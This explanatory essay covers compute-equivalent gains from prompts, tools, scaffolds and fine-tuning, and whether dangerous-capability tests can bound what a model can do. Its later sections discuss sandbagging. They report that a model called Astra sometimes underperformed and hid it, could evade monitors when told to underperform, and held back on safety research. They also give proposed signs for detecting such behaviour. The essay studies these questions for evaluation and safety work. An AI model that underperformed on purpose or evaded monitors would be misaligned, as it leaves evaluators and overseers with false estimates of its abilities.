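Gains from better elicitation are measured in different units, such as marks on a maths test, points on a hacking benchmark and shifts in people's opinions, so it is hard to tell which gain was largest. Some researchers therefore convert them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training compute is a reasonable common unit because models trained with more of it tend to do better at most tasks. METR made a cruder comparison of this kind when it compared its gains with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

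### The definition

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a post-training enhancement in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
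4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the CEG.

If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and the model would have needed five times the training compute to score 55% without it, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5. An enhancement that adds nothing has a CEG of 1, and one that lowers the score has a CEG below 1. The definition assumes that developers train efficiently, so that the model's training compute is the least that could have reached its score without the enhancement.

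Estimating C′ is the difficult part, because researchers don't usually train a larger model just to find out how much compute it needs to match the enhanced one. They can calculate C′ if the score rises by a constant s points with each tenfold increase in compute. If the enhancement adds d points, the CEG is then 10^(d/s).

Hackenburg and colleagues measured both effects in their persuasion experiments. Ten times the training compute added 1.59 points to a model's effect on opinions, and a prompt to supply facts and evidence added 2.29. The prompt's CEG is therefore 10^(2.29/1.59), or about 28. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points, a CEG of about 1.9. These conversions are rough because 1.59 is an average over many models and the true relationship may be less regular. Still, a tester who left out the better prompt would have missed a gain that otherwise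 takes roughly 28 times the training compute.

### Why published scores often give only a lower limit

Davidson and colleagues took scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments. Those papers usually cover only a few model sizes, so the team could seldom find the exact point at which an ordinary model matches an enhanced one.

They looked instead for a small model with an enhancement that outscored a larger model without it. If scores rise with compute and the larger model scores below p*, then C′ must be greater than the larger model's training compute. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is therefore a lower limit on the CEG. The CEG itself could be just above that limit or many times higher.

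One example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and learning to use the tools took roughly 10¹⁹ more, or about 0.1%. Davidson and colleagues compared it with larger models that had no tools.

| Type of question | Larger model that Toolformer beat | Training compute of the larger model | CEG of the tools |
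|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, maths and dates | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Above 20 |
| Question answering | OPT, 66 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Above 7 |
| Translation | None | — | About 1 |

For the first row, 3.1 × 10²³ divided by 1.5 × 10²² is about 20.7. The translation result is odd because the model could call a translator but did not do significantly better with it.

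The true figure could be below the lower limit of 20. Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in their design and training data as well as in their tools, and some of Toolformer's advantage may come from those differences. Davidson and colleagues found this problem in two of their 13 estimates. A more common problem is inefficient training of the larger model, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and so inflates the CEG.

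### Estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues also estimated the cost of each enhancement. Some need one-time fine-tuning, which the table gives as a share of the original training compute. Others make every answer more expensive to produce, and the last column gives the new running cost as a multiple of the old one.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
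| Few-shot examples | Above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Above 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Above 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on school maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
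| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Above 67 on hard maths; about 5 on easier science and maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Above 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tasks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

LATS has a model try several possible next steps, test them, and reflect on its failures before it continues. The very large figure for InstructGPT comes from human raters who judged the same quality that OpenAI had trained the model for, and Davidson and colleagues call this estimate overly optimistic. Training on a stronger model's explanations can't improve the strongest model, because there is no stronger model to provide them.

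Most of the estimates are above 5 and many are above 20. Epoch AI, which took part in the study, gives the typical range as 5 to 30. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Outsiders who can't afford to train a large model can therefore afford many of the methods that improve one.

Davidson and colleagues don't have much confidence in any single figure, though they think the estimates are informative as a group. Their second analysis of chain of thought shows why caution is justified. The first estimate used Google's PaLM models. On some benchmarks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters and written reasoning beat PaLM with 540 billion parameters and no written reasoning. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute. But that was too little text for a model of its size, so the extra compute improved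 its performance less than it should have, and the estimated compute-equivalent gain (CEG) came out too high.

The second estimate used later models, which had probably had more suitable training. On seven of eight benchmarks, the CEG of chain of thought was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the formula gave a meaningless 0.05 because, without written reasoning, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The benchmarks were also less mathematical than the original ones, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict. But the CEG is only a rough guide, since changing the models and tasks can lower it from 9 to below 2.

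The running costs are uncertain too. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS costs about 80 times as much as a single answer. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos counted the model's calls differently and got 168 times. They report that the developers of LATS confirmed this figure.

### Reading the gain off a curve

With enough models from one family, researchers can replace the lower limit with an estimate. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training (the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text) GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

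Epoch AI plotted the benchmark scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, against their pre-training compute and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at very low and very high scores. It found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided that by the ordinary model's compute. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the ratio was about 9.

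The result depends largely on how steep the curve is. If the curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute and runs from 0% to 100%, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1, at its high reasoning setting, scored 77%, so the odds rose from 0.92 to 3.35, a factor of 3.6. The table shows the CEG this implies for curves of different steepness. The three factors it uses for a tenfold increase in compute are illustrations, not Epoch AI's fitted values.

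| Factor by which ten times the compute multiplies the odds | CEG implied by a rise from 48% to 77% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15 |
| 3.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 |

A modest error in the curve therefore changes the answer by a factor of two or more, and Epoch AI had few models to fit it to. The effect is worse near the top of a benchmark. On the middle curve, improving from 50% to 52% corresponds to about 1.15 times the compute, while improving from 95% to 97% corresponds to about 2.5 times.

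Epoch AI repeated the calculation with other pairs of models and on two sets of maths problems. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with several versions of o1 and with o3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The CEGs ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, so the gain in the Claude models can also be roughly divided between reasoning training and longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because their effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a little over threefold from each. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

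Epoch AI writes that "several things about our methodology are quite suspicious". The model pairs are guesses, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. Some models may have been trained on benchmark questions. Newer models also benefit from better pre-training methods, which the curve does not account for, and Epoch AI thinks this may have made its estimates too low. It still considers the results fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks.

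A later paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tries to map the best attainable score instead of the typical one. It uses about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate scores near the top of the range for each amount of pre-training compute, also with a sigmoid. This curve is better suited to studying understatement, because a model that scores well below it for its compute may have had poor post-training or elicitation, though it may also simply be a worse model.

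GPT-4o's users could not have turned it into o1, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 9 between the two models doesn't mean that GPT-4o's pre-release tests were wrong. Someone with the weights could in principle have made that change with little extra compute. In a post written with policy researchers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI also warns that laws that use training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, such as the EU's AI Act, can miss a gain of this kind. Two models on the same side of a threshold may differ in capability as much as if one had been trained with nine times the compute of the other.

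### Converting the gain into months

Developers increase their training compute every year, so a CEG can also be expressed as the time this growth would take to produce the same improvement. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time in months is 12 × log(CEG) / log(g). For o1's CEG of 9 and fivefold annual growth, that is 12 × log(9) / log(5), or about 16 months.

The growth rate is reasonably well supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated November 5, 2026, says the training compute of the leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. For a wider set of AI models since 2010, it finds growth of 4.4 times a year, which would lengthen the 16 months to 18.

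| CEG | Months at 4 times a year | Months at 5 times a year | Months at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| 9 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 | 34 | 31 |

Uncertainty about the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) matters far more than uncertainty about the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI's CEG range of 1 to 100 for reasoning models corresponds to between zero and almost three years of that growth.

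Training compute may also grow more slowly in future. Part of the growth since 2020 came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and developers did not add chips faster to make up for it, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and a CEG of 9 would equal 21 months of growth.

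The conversion counts only compute. Developers also find better training methods and better data, so a new model would probably reach o1's score sooner than 16 months of compute growth alone suggests. Epoch AI also measured the CEG in pre-training compute, but its growth rate counts pre-training and later training together. The difference between pre-training and total compute was small when reasoning training took up a few per cent of the total. By 2025, though, the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI expected that it could soon make up most of the total. The 16 months are therefore best read as an illustration of a factor of 9, not as a forecast of when another model will catch up.

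### Adding up many enhancements

A model that stays available for years will gain from every enhancement that people invent in that time. Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate the total gain for SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk, by asking how much a model would improve after its weights were stolen or published. They published the work as preparation for experiments and warn that it contains a lot of guesswork.

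They gathered CEGs from published papers, mostly the ones Davidson and colleagues had used, and lowered many of them to reflect a typical task instead of the benchmark each paper used. They sorted the enhancements into five types and kept a running total for each. By October 2023, the totals were 169 for extra training on special data, 161 for ways of choosing among answers, 45 for prompts, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools.

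Multiplying the five totals gives about 860 million, which nobody would believe. Enhancements overlap, as the features of Palisade's hacking scaffold did. Lifland and colleagues therefore count the largest total in full and shrink each smaller one by a growing amount. With the totals in descending order from C₀ to C₄ and a constant M, the combined CEG is:

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

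They chose 0.6 for M, partly by checking which value gave plausible combinations. With that constant, the October 2023 totals combine to about 45,000.

The result still looks too high. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a CEG of 45,000 would make it as capable as an ordinary model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is nearly 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. No combination of prompts, tools and fine-tuning from 2023 made GPT-3 anywhere near that capable. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues think no enhancement could make GPT-2, released in 2019, match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the CEG for that task below 10,000.

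They were more interested in the trend, which depends heavily on M:

| Constant M | Growth in the combined CEG per year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4 times |
| 0.45 | About 6 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | About 40 times |

Over the same period, developers increased training compute about fivefold a year. Under the lowest assumption, enhancements to an old model would therefore have added slightly less than this growth did, and under the highest, far more. The table mainly shows how little anyone knows about how enhancements combine. Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the central figure of 10 too seriously.

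Davidson and colleagues generally expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements, but they found few papers that test enhancements both separately and together. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 4 for the ReAct loop and about 400 for LATS. The two together reached about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. This surprised them, since they had expected the two methods to overlap almost completely. But each figure comes from a line through only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

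The estimate may also overstate the gains from better methods, because newer scaffolds use far more computation per answer than older ones, and part of the trend reflects that increase. On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues left out unmeasured improvements. They expected the two errors to roughly cancel out but offer no evidence that the errors are similar in size.

### Newer figures for agents and long runs

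More recent work on agents tends to measure cost instead of training compute. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models on several agent benchmarks and records accuracy and price. Most of the benchmarks have results from both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that benchmark.

In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a given level of AI performance usually becomes about ten times cheaper each year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of progress. Across their data, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model did.

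The gain differed between models. On one scientific programming benchmark, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests general assistants, a web research scaffold improved some models and made others worse. It changed the ranking so much that any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order. A single CEG for a scaffold would hide this variation, because the figure depends on which model a researcher tests.

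These results also have limits. The general-purpose scaffold is the baseline, so a weak one would make every alternative look good. The specialised scaffolds may suit their benchmarks too closely to help elsewhere. Claude Opus did much of the data analysis under the researchers' direction. The figure of 100 is the best case, and it doesn't contradict METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds on average.

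Unlike the CEGs from 2023, a comparison at equal accuracy and lower cost gives a scaffold no credit for spending more. *Just a Wrapper?* could separate a scaffold's benefit from the effect of extra spending because its data included prices, but many experiments can't. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested scaffolds for the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, including one that prompts the agent to report a difficulty before it continues. Within each set-up, the scaffolds with higher average scores also used more computation. More thinking may have produced the better scores, or agents that got further into a game may have used more computation because they had more left to do. OpenAI's correction to the way Sol's scaffold stored its reasoning is a clearer case, because the score rose while the number of tokens fell.

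*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can reach the same score by using about 25 times as many tokens. The example behind the estimate suggests a lower figure of about 14 times. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

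If using 25 times the tokens is equivalent to ten times the training compute, some of the enhancements from 2023 look much less impressive. LATS, with a CEG of at least 10, should need about 25 times the computation per answer, but it used 80 to 168 times. Picking the best of 100 answers, with a CEG of at least 26, should need about 100 times, but it used 200. The true CEGs may be higher than these lower limits, and an exchange rate from recent models may not suit older ones. Even so, most of what those two methods achieved could have come from using more computation per answer. Toolformer's gain can't be explained this way because the computation needed to run the model did not change.

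Extra tokens can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, although newer models could use more tokens before that happened. An old model therefore can't reach an arbitrarily large CEG, however many tokens it uses. The exchange rate between tokens and training compute also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service conversations.

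### Where the measure breaks down

A very large CEG sometimes reflects the benchmark more than the enhancement. If a score barely rises with training compute, even a small improvement corresponds to an enormous increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues used a fitted line to estimate the CEG from combining extra scientific training with majority voting on a set of hard maths problems. They got 1.2 million, which they thought implausible.

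The persuasion experiments raise the same difficulty. The most persuasive combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the difference corresponds to about 12,000 times the compute. No one could train a leading model at that scale, and Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text for a training run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. It calls the compute behind a very large CEG "a purely fictional hypothetical". The figure shows that better elicitation produced a gain that larger models would not match for a long time, but it doesn't show that the elicited model resembles one trained with 12,000 times the compute in any other way.

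More training compute improves nearly all of a model's abilities, while most enhancements improve only some. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with history. Reasoning training improved a wider range of abilities than most enhancements, yet about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photo was taken. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method works best, so published compute-equivalent gains are probably higher than those a randomly chosen task would give.

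The gain also depends on model size. On GSM8K, written reasoning greatly helped the largest PaLM but made the smallest slightly worse, which means a CEG below 1. If gains grow with size, the 2023 estimates may be too low for today's much larger models. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar pattern in pre-training, where the innovations responsible for most of the past decade's efficiency gains help more as compute increases. Davidson and colleagues' second estimate for chain of thought is evidence against such growth, since on most benchmarks the benefit did not noticeably increase between models of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters.

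For some scaffolds, it isn't clear that any amount of extra training would produce the same ability in a model of the same size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes training models to reproduce a scaffolded model's results without the scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the scaffolded model. Larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. The paper also gives a theoretical reason, which is that under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model that writes only a short chain of reasoning can't carry out some search procedures that a scaffold can. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can still exist in such cases, but it has to refer to a larger model or to one that thinks for longer.

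The measure is least useful for agents, where some of the largest elicitation gaps occur. A language model without tools can't run a program, however much compute went into its training. There may be no amount of training compute C′ at which a model without tools would match GPT-4 Turbo's results in Naptime. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues declined to give a CEG for several scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent scaffold with another. Lifland and colleagues came to think the measure has "serious flaws" and tentatively recommended that future work forecast scores on the tasks that matter directly.

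## Can a test result serve as an upper bound

A developer that releases a model without extra safeguards is assuming limits on what any user can get it to do. Pre-release test scores show only what one team got the model to do, usually over a few weeks. Researchers disagree about whether better testing could justify the assumption, and company policies on this question have changed more than once.

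### What a failed test proves

One success proves that a model has an ability, provided that the model did not cheat or find a leaked answer. A failed test cannot prove that the model lacks the ability, because a different prompt, tool, budget or fine-tuning run might bring it out. No team can try them all, and some methods have not been invented yet.

A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can write a certain exploit, and that the test would reveal this ability 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 17%. If the test would reveal the ability only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

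Testers seldom know that detection rate. The password experiments measured it for abilities that researchers had hidden themselves, which may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Repeating a weak test doesn't help much, because every run has the same faults. If the model needs a debugger and never gets one, testers learn little more from ten failures than from one.

### The case against upper bounds

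Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on AI capabilities. They argue that more thorough testing will not change this as long as testers judge ability only from behaviour.

They first argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out all of a model's ability, and that further training, a new scaffold or a new way of using the model could turn a failure into a success. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's large improvement in Naptime. But Meta's original test gave the model no tools, so the example shows that a poor test can miss a great deal. When METR replaced one competent scaffold with another, it found no significant gain.

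ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence for their view, because Astra scored 62.7% in one working scaffold and 99.9% in another. Careful testers can check that they have used the methods they know about, but not how much an unknown method would add.

Barnett and Thiergart then point out that models can learn during a task from the text they receive, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills along the way. This is plausible, though they offer no experiment, but it is much less plausible for a model that fails badly. Lifland and colleagues thought that no enhancement could make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, and few researchers would disagree. That judgment sets an upper bound in practice, although it depends on general knowledge about small models as well as on scores.

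The argument about unknown threats is harder to answer. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and a model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that people would miss. A larger budget for the existing tests would not help find such threats. Users have already found abilities that developers had not measured, such as naming the author of an unpublished text.

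Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where testers need to consider only what people can get a model to do. A model that pursued its own aims might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that people can demonstrate, but nobody can write examples of a skill that no human has. A model with its own aims would also have a reason to hide what it could do. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes underperformed and concealed it, but found no sign that this was strategic.

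For misuse, they accept that a test result can in principle be an upper bound, if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think current tests are extremely likely to fall short of this.

### Testers who stand in for attackers

Josh Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out when testers could meet that standard. Clymer treats a capability evaluation as a way to cap some measure of harm in one deployment, such as the number of security holes a model could slip into a company's code each month. The evaluation doesn't have to cover everything the model could ever do.

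In Clymer's scheme, a team of testers plays the part of the people who might misuse the model. If the team is at least as capable as those people and still fails, that is good evidence that the attackers would fail too. His example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably both more numerous and individually more skilled than the terrorists.

The comparison also depends on time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the tests that developers run on a model close to a threshold take between a few days and a couple of weeks. In two weeks, 100 people do about four person-years of work. A lone attacker would need four years to match that, but a state laboratory with 50 specialists would need about a month. Barnett and Thiergart write that state attackers' abilities are secret, so testers can't easily tell whether they have matched those abilities.

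Attackers with little skill can also copy what other people discover. Ordinary users far outnumber any team of testers, so they may find a rare ability that the team missed and post online how to use it.

Clymer recognises that a deployment changes as outsiders publish better scaffolds and training methods. He doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so he proposes assessing the model as people can use it today and repeating the tests as methods improve. The testers can keep up because they can read the same publications as the attackers. If the new tests show a dangerous gain, the developer can tighten its safeguards.

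This works only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss after publishing the weights, so when it studied worst-case training, it had to anticipate years of improvements by others. The same problem arises if someone steals a closed model's weights.

Clymer treats deliberate underperformance separately, because a skilled team learns little from a model that is holding back. He suggests three signs that a model is not doing so:

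- It cannot work out how to underperform convincingly.
- Its scores follow the trend set by earlier models.
- It does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as one would expect.

He also thinks that if a model held back on a few tasks, the unexpected weakness would stand out, and that if it held back on many, its developer would probably train the behaviour away while trying to improve the model.

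When Clymer wrote, he thought models were barely capable of the reasoning involved. That reassurance is now out of date, since Astra could evade monitors when OpenAI told it to underperform. His dilemma has held up better. Astra did less than it could on safety research, and OpenAI's staff noticed when a stalled project moved quickly after they switched to another model.

Clymer recommends fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task if underperformance is a real possibility, but he sees gaps in that method too. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model held back on only one of the test tasks, the training would not have targeted that behavior. Human demonstrations may also teach a model a worse strategy than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human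 participants.

### Forecasts instead of guarantees

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepts that no test can guarantee what a model will never do, and proposes a forecast instead. Testers would estimate a 95% range for the scores a model might reach if, for example, a motivated group spent $1 million over four years improving it. If the top of that range crossed a threshold, the developer would treat the model as having crossed it.

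AISI's hacking tests illustrate what such a forecast would involve. A fivefold increase in the token budget let models solve about another 8% of the tasks, or roughly 3.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, a budget 100 times as large would add about 23 points and raise a model's score from 40% to 63%. If the threshold were 70% and the forecast's range ran up to 75%, the central forecast would be below the threshold, but Hobbhahn's rule would still require the developer to act as if the model had crossed it.

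The forecast could be wrong, because the gains could stop abruptly or a better scaffold could add to them. Hobbhahn wants testers to compare old forecasts with what people later achieved, and to predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times the effort would produce. Over time, this would show how far off such predictions tend to be.

Existing estimates are very imprecise. Lifland and colleagues estimate that combined enhancements grow by a factor of 4 to 40 each year, depending on one uncertain constant. With ranges that wide, Hobbhahn's rule would place many models above a threshold. That might be the right result when so little is known, but developers would have to accept the consequences.

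A forecast also depends on the kinds of improvement that have already occurred. A forecaster who had seen only the gains from small changes in prompt wording would probably not have predicted the 39 points that PaLM gained on school maths problems by writing out its reasoning.

### Comparison with an older model

The Frontier Model Forum describes a method that compares a new model with earlier ones instead of estimating a ceiling directly. If the new model scores consistently lower than one the developer already considers safe without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can apply the same safeguards to it.

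Thousands or millions of people have already tried to get more out of the older model, which gives the method evidence that no laboratory could collect. If both models would gain equally from better elicitation, the size of that gain doesn't matter. Suppose the older model scored 40% at release and users later raised it to 55%. A new model that scores 35% should then reach about 50%, still below the older model's 55%, a level that has caused no serious harm.

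Models don't always gain equally from better test conditions. Answering directly, with one attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 on Meta's buffer-overflow tasks and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02, so they looked almost equally harmless. In Naptime, with ten attempts, they scored 0.12 and 1.00 respectively. A weak test can mislead evaluators about which model is more capable, as well as about how capable each one is.

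The Forum recommends giving both models the same kinds of prompts, testing them at similar stages of development, and checking whether low scores reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance. It also recommends a separate expert assessment when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as computer use, even if its ordinary scores are lower.

The comparison is least useful for a developer's strongest model, because there is no older model of equal ability to compare it with. The comparison also covers each model only on its own. An attacker could use one model for ideas and another for technical details, and the two together might succeed where each would fail alone.

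### How late a test can detect a danger

Retesting limits the damage from an underestimate only if the new tests catch the danger soon enough. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the delay in detection. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity. Each AI model has a true level of danger on that scale, which testers estimate by the most severe danger they demonstrate. The estimate is a lower bound because tests above the true level never demonstrate a danger and tests below it sometimes miss one.

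Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, r, which describes how good the tests are at detecting danger there. If the threshold is y* and the true level is y, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is:

P(miss) = e^(−A), where A is the area under the sensitivity curve between y* and y

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the danger from new AI systems rises by one level per period. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones.

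| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost none | 0.5 periods |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Strong up to level 6, very few above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to level 6, very few above | 40% | 1.27 periods |

A sensitivity of 0.5 for the weak tests reproduces the second and fourth rows. If it holds over all five levels above the threshold, A is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is 8%. If it falls to 0.1 above level 6, A is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the chance rises to 41%. The shorter delay in the last row is not an improvement, because the average leaves out the crossings that the tests never detect.

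If developers set the threshold above the difficulty at which test tasks become scarce, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% even with the strong tests. Real tests often have few tasks at the highest difficulties. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and Astra has already scored full marks on ExploitBench.

Bova and colleagues found that if testers concentrated every test above the threshold, they would track the danger very badly as it rose and might be surprised when it crossed the threshold. They recommend dividing resources between severe dangers and those close to the current estimate.

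The paper's numbers are illustrative, and its mathematical model leaves out false alarms. The model also assumes that one scale can rank every danger, although an AI system might be good at hacking and poor at biology. The paper leaves a corresponding estimate of what AI systems cannot do for future work, so it does not supply the upper bound that a release decision needs.

They also discuss why developers might not act on a detection. Under a tight deadline, a company may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. The model would then look safer than its tests had shown.

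### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin allows for later gains even when the model's limit is unknown. One way to choose its size is to measure how much people improved an earlier model after its release.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 45%. The previous model scored 30% before release, and the best outside result with that model a year later was 40%, so the measured elicitation gap is 10 points. The table also shows a case where the best outside result was 50%, which doubles the gap to 20 points.

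| | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60% | 60% |
| Margin | 10 points | 20 points |
| Score at which the developer must act | 50% | 40% |
| New model's score | 45% | 45% |
| New model's expected score after a year | 55% | 65% |
| Decision | Release without extra safeguards | Add safeguards before release |

The new model and its score are the same in both columns. Only the evidence about the previous model differs, and the release decision depends on that evidence. A developer that never retested its old models would not know which column described its situation.

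The size of the margin can change a test's outcome. Astra scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test, one of OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology, where the provisional threshold is 0.600. Its score would stay below the threshold with a margin of 0.05 added, but not with 0.10.

A margin based on one earlier model's gain may be far too small for the next model. In Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain was 0.11. Allowing for the same gain in GPT-4 Turbo would have predicted a score of 0.13, but the model reached 1.00. The margin should allow for the largest plausible gain, not the average one, particularly when the new model is more capable than the old.

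A developer that measured the gap over one year also has no basis for assuming that the margin will last for three years. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques, treating a result as valid for a limited time, or both, and deciding in advance when to test again.

Wider margins require safeguards on models that may be harmless. Anthropic accepted this drawback when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having shown that the model needed them.

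### Buffers and retests in Anthropic's policies

The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies included a buffer between the ability that would raise an alarm and the ability that would be dangerous. According to Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI's framework relied on the same idea without stating it. They object that the warning ability may not appear first, because a single improvement in elicitation could bring out both abilities at once, leaving no time to respond.

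A buffer can leave little room for error. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a buffer of 6× in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as extra computation. Its replacement called for a new assessment after 4× growth. If a company used both numbers, a model could score just below the alarm level and grow by 4× before the next assessment, leaving only 1.5× to cover any ability the tests had missed. Epoch AI's central estimate for the gain from reasoning training is around 10×, which would exceed the whole buffer.

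Anthropic dropped the 6× buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be.

| | 2023 policy | October 2024 policy | Policy in force from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assessment | Every three months | After 4× effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra reports for significantly more capable models |
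| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Match the effort expected of attackers | No set amount |
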